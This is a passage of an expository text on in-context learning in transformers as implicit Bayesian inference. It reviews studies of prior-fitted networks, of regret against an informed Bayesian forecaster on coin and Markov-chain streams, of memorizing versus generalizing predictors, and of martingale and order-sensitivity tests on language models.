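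The weights then store the model and the prior, which all the streams share. Anything specific to the current stream, such as the number of heads so far, has to be in the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes the stream. A *transformer*, the architecture of current language models, can use the whole stream so far for every forecast. It does not have to turn a simplified posterior into the next prior, as TrueSkill does, but the computation per forecast grows with the length of the stream.

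### Two papers from 2021

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why a model like GPT-3 can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They argued that a document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model must infer a hidden "concept" from the earlier words to predict the later ones. When a prompt contains several examples of one task, the model infers their shared concept in the same way. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

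Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset of this kind, on which both transformers and an older type of network learned in context. The networks were sensitive to the order of the examples, and this sensitivity later became the main objection to the Bayesian account.

A month later, Samuel Müller and colleagues used the idea as a tool in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). The user chooses a prior, draws many artificial datasets from it, and trains a transformer to predict held-out outcomes in each. The resulting *prior-data fitted network* takes a real dataset and outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass. For Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, this was orders of magnitude faster than standard sampling and variational methods.

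The speed comes from doing most of the computation in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation needed to learn from each new dataset into a single round of pretraining. With this approach, the user has to be able to simulate from the prior but doesn't need to write down a likelihood. TabPFN, which supplied the forecasts for martingale posteriors on data tables, is a network of this type.

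When the exact Bayesian estimate takes little computation, researchers can measure how closely a trained transformer matches it. *Universal priors* (2026) does this with mixtures of two, five or ten known distributions, chosen so that even the exact Bayesian estimator makes sizable errors. The transformer's estimates differed from the exact ones by much less than those errors.

### Measuring the gap in bits

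*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compares transformers with a Bayesian forecaster on streams of symbols. This forecaster, called *informed Bayes*, has the correct model and prior but, like the transformer, has to learn each new stream's parameters from the stream itself. Feder and Urbanke measure each forecaster's expected extra loss on the next symbol relative to a forecaster that knows the parameters. They call this regret, but it is the redundancy of a single forecast.

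For their simplest sources, coins, they trained one small two-layer network on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. On new streams with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian forecasters was 2.290 bits. Clarke and Barron's formula gives about 2.28 bits, since learning a bias of 0.2 under a uniform prior adds about 3.28 bits and choosing between two biases adds about 1 bit.

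The other sources are *Markov chains*, each described by a table that gives the probabilities of the next symbol for each current symbol. In the *product source*, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and each half of the pair follows its own chain. Someone who knows this has to learn only 112 free numbers instead of the 4,032 in an unrestricted table. A two-layer network was at most 0.124 bits per symbol worse than informed Bayes. Two four-layer networks with the same amount of training reduced that maximum to 0.044 and 0.049 bits.

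Feder and Urbanke suggest how a transformer does this. *Attention*, the part of each layer that gathers information from earlier positions, can find past occurrences of the current symbol and count what followed them. The rest of the network then has to convert the counts into a forecast. This conversion depends on the prior, so the two coin networks give different forecasts after the same tosses.

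### When the structure is hidden

A harder version of the product source has 16 symbols, for pairs of values from 1 to 2 and 1 to 8, and assigns the pairs to symbols at random in every stream. The forecaster has to work out which symbols belong together. Informed Bayes does this by averaging over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments. After 1,024 symbols, the results were:

| Forecaster | Extra loss on the next symbol (bits) | Total loss above informed Bayes (bits) |
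|---|---|---|
| Informed Bayes | 0.038 | 0 |
| Eight layers | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| Four layers | 0.107 and 0.056 | 88.8 and 37.2 |
| Two layers | 0.128 and 0.120 | 99.8 and 98.6 |
| Bayes, ignoring the pairs | 0.124 | – |

Where two figures are given, they come from training runs with different random seeds. All the networks in the table trained on 25.6 million streams. The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian forecaster who ignores the pairs. With a quarter of the training, their extra losses were 0.143 and 0.134 bits, so more training helped them only slightly. The eight-layer networks nearly matched informed Bayes by the end of training.

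The eight-layer networks do less well on total loss. Informed Bayes loses 27.5 bits because it has to infer the assignment, close to the maximum of $\log_2 259{,}459{,}200 = 28.0$. The eight-layer networks lose another 8.5 to 9.6 bits. The gap between them and informed Bayes is largest at around 256 symbols, when several assignments are still plausible and the exact forecast averages over all of them.

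The four-layer results also show that size alone doesn't determine the extra loss. Two networks with the same design and amount of training ended with extra losses that differed by a factor of almost two.

### Tests outside the training conditions

A network could match Bayes on familiar streams for many reasons. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out what informed Bayes would do in four further tests and compared the networks with it. Two of the tests used streams unlike any in training:

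| Test | Informed Bayes (bits) | Network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled symbol labels: extra loss after 1,024 symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Both transition tables replaced: extra loss after 1,024 symbols | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| Symbol never seen before: saving compared with a uniform forecast | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Use of symbol order: saving after 64 symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

In the first test, networks trained on the 64-symbol product source received streams with shuffled labels. The two halves of each pair, as the networks had learned to read them, no longer followed separate chains. Informed Bayes can fit only separate chains, so its extra loss never disappears, and its calculated limit is 2.237 bits per symbol. In that limit, informed Bayes loses 5.3 bits per symbol, compared with 3.1 for a forecaster who knows the source and 6 for uniform guessing. The networks matched informed Bayes less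 closely early in the stream. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network lost 0.209 bits more than informed Bayes, and the four-layer networks lost about 0.06 more.

The second test replaced one or both transition tables after 256 symbols. Because the halves are independent, replacing both tables should add twice as much loss as replacing one. After 1,024 symbols, replacing one table had added 0.1725 bits to the network's loss, so replacing both should have added 0.345, and the measured value was 0.350. This test is less demanding than the direct comparison with Bayes in the table, because the prediction starts from the network's own loss and any forecaster that treats the two halves separately and alike would satisfy it.

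The third test used a source in which all 64 rows of the transition table are variations on one unknown list of symbol frequencies. When a symbol first appears, there is no data on what follows it, but the other rows give some information. The network used that information almost as well as the Bayesian predictor. On a source whose rows shared no unknown frequencies, it correctly made nearly uniform forecasts for new symbols.

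For the fourth test, Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on the same streams with the symbols shuffled, so it could learn how common each symbol was but not which symbols tended to follow others. The difference between the two networks' losses measures the value of symbol order, and it matched the Bayesian value. When the source made order irrelevant, looking for patterns in the order slightly increased the loss of both the network and the Bayesian predictor.

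The network stopped matching the Bayesian predictor in a test with the two-bias coin. Feder and Urbanke tested the network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 with a coin that switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. By then tails led by about 77, and the Bayesian odds against 0.8 were around $10^{46}$ to 1. Training streams practically never reversed such a lead, so the network had no chance to learn the Bayesian response. Its forecasts differed from those of informed Bayes by up to 0.17 bits per toss, and they were better where the difference was largest. The network trained on all biases stayed within 0.01 bits of Bayes on the same streams.

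### Memorizing the training coins

This argument depends on drawing fresh parameters for every stream. If a network trains repeatedly on the same 100 coins, the prior that minimizes its training loss puts all its weight on those 100 biases. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the forecaster with this prior the *memorizing predictor*. The *generalizing predictor* instead uses as its prior the distribution from which the training coins were drawn.

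When the only two training coins have biases of 0.2 and 0.8, drawn from a uniform distribution, the generalizing predictor is Laplace's rule. After ten heads in a row, it assigns probability 0.917 to another head, while the memorizing predictor assigns 0.8.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on urns with several types of balls, on linear regressions and on a classification task. With many different training tasks, the networks behaved like the generalizing predictor. With an intermediate number, they behaved like the generalizing predictor at first and later like the memorizing one. The early generalizing needs explaining, because the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss.

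Their explanation is a second level of Bayesian updating, over the two predictors. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks. $K_G$ and $K_M$ measure their complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data. A list of 1,000 urns takes more space than a rule for counting balls, so the second term favors the generalizing predictor. The first term grows with training and eventually outweighs the second.

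The network's forecast should then be the average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds. With only three fitted numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, for each set of training runs, the formula closely reproduced the networks' forecasts. In linear regression, it explained 97% of their variance on average. It also predicted that the time before memorization grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If $\alpha$ were ½, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time. Experiments confirmed the faster growth, and wider networks memorized more readily.

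Wurgaft and colleagues chose the three numbers by fitting the formula to the networks' forecasts, so the close fit is less surprising than an equally accurate prediction from the training data alone would be. The formula's weights on the two predictors also depend only on training, whereas a fully Bayesian forecaster would change them while reading a stream, for instance when the tosses clearly did not come from any of the training coins. This difference matters least for streams from the training tasks, and the researchers fitted the formula only to those.

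### Do language models pass a Bayesian test?

Nobody chose a prior for a language model trained on ordinary text, so there is no exact forecast to compare it with. Researchers can still check whether its forecasts of coin tosses are consistent with some prior on the coin's bias. By de Finetti's theorem, such forecasts must be exchangeable. This implies the martingale property, which requires every future toss to have the same probability of heads given the tosses so far.

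Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a clinical trial to explain why it would matter if a language model's predictions were not Bayesian. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks the model to generate the rest. If the model's forecast for the next patient changes on average after it has generated results for some other patients, it has gained information without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

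In one study, Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models received 50 coin tosses and generated more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. With normally distributed numbers, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a text-based task about symptoms and diseases. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty about the coin also shrank too slowly as the data increased.

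Falck and colleagues acknowledge that long continuations are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. They therefore based their argument mainly on shorter continuations.

A model that fails this test may still be doing Bayesian updating, under a prior that includes sequences that are not exchangeable. Informed Bayes for Feder and Urbanke's Markov chains would fail too, because the next symbol and the one after it have different distributions. A language model may likewise give some weight to the possibility that a list of heads and tails follows a pattern, or that a person made it up. Failing does show that the model does not treat the tosses as exchangeable, which is a serious fault if the user knows that they are.

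Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether the martingale property also fails in ordinary question answering. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The model was also reading its own answers instead of new data, so the result is weak evidence about how it learns from observations.

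### What a violation adds to the loss

Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers violate the martingale property. In the first version of their paper, *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025), they argued that transformers still perform optimally in information-theoretic terms. In a later revision, they examine how many bits the violations add to the log loss.

Its main identity is the training equation from the start of this section, summed over a stream. If the data follow the Bayesian forecaster's own distribution, the model's expected loss exceeds the forecaster's by the sum over all rounds of the expected $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$, where $b$ is the Bayesian forecast and $q$ is the model's.

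The part due to order can then be separated out. Suppose the model gives forecast $q^g$ when the past observations appear in order $g$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

$$E_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + \sum_y b(y)\big(\log \bar q(y) - E_g[\log q^g(y)]\big).$$

The last term is the extra loss from using a single order. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

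For example, suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.55 for one order of the past tosses and 0.65 for the other. The model violates exchangeability, but its average forecast matches the Bayesian one. The violation adds an average of 0.0076 bits of log loss per forecast, or 7.6 bits over 1,000 forecasts.

Chlon and colleagues compared the losses of two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with those of the add-half rule. They mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' probabilities to prevent infinite losses. After 256 coin tosses, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7B model and 0.011 for the 14B model. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

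After 256 tosses, the add-half rule loses only about 0.003 bits per toss more than someone who knows the bias. The 7B model's additional loss is about seven times that, and the 14B model's about four times, though both are small fractions of the one bit that a fair coin toss carries. Most of this additional loss comes from sensitivity to the order of the tosses. Averaging the forecasts over many orders reduced it to 0.002 bits for the 7B model and 0.001 bits for the 14B model.

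A model that counts outcomes would also come close to the add-half rule on a long stream. Chlon and colleagues therefore included a plug-in predictor that forecasts the observed share of heads, with the same 1% adjustment. After four tosses, the order-averaged forecasts were closer to the add-half rule than to the plug-in predictor by 0.134 bits for the 7B model and 0.147 bits for the 14B model. By 256 tosses, the two reference predictors give the same forecasts, so the difference disappears.

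This control rules out only a crude alternative. For coins, smoothed counting and Bayesian updating give the same forecasts, so no coin experiment can distinguish them. Linear regression is a better test because only the Bayesian forecast widens for unfamiliar inputs; the plug-in forecast does not. The Qwen models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the plug-in forecast in 86% to 95% of cases, but they were still far from it. With 16 examples, the 7B model's divergence was 0.47 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 0.63 bits from the plug-in forecast.

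Chlon and colleagues took activations from a prompt with one count of heads and copied a small part of them into a prompt with another count. In the 7B model, this moved the forecast 85% to 88% of the way to the first prompt's forecast, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses a count in its activations to make the forecast.

The second concerned the signals that tell a transformer where each symbol is in the stream. Small transformers trained on coin tosses without these signals made forecasts that did not depend on the order of the tosses. When Chlon and colleagues instead altered a trained model, restarting the 7B model's position numbers at every example, its forecasts varied far less with order but got worse, with log loss rising by about 3%.

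### From synthetic streams to natural text

An exact comparison requires a synthetic source, because the prior is known only for such sources. Feder and Urbanke used sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters, far smaller than a language model. Even a perfect match in loss would not show how a network computes its forecasts.

Feder and Urbanke expect their correspondence to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Natural text does not meet this condition, because popular passages appear many times, which favors memorizing, and the mix of subjects has no simple description. A language model's good forecasts for coin tosses show that it can count outcomes and smooth the counts, but they are weak evidence that it maintains anything like a posterior over the possible meanings of a legal argument.

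Some consequences may still apply to language models. Feder and Urbanke predict that a language model will keep a higher loss on text unlike its training data, however long the prompt, as in the test with shuffled labels. They also predict that it will adapt to a change as slowly as a forecaster who assumes nothing changes. The second prediction is more doubtful, because ordinary documents often change subject and the best forecaster for them would allow for changes.

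Researchers can measure the extra loss from order on natural text without a Bayesian reference by averaging a model's forecasts over different orders. Chlon and colleagues did this for 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.002 nats per question. When the model instead had to answer from separate pieces of evidence, averaging over orders of the evidence lowered the loss much more, by about 0.10 nats per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction on the same task was only 0.01 nats per token.
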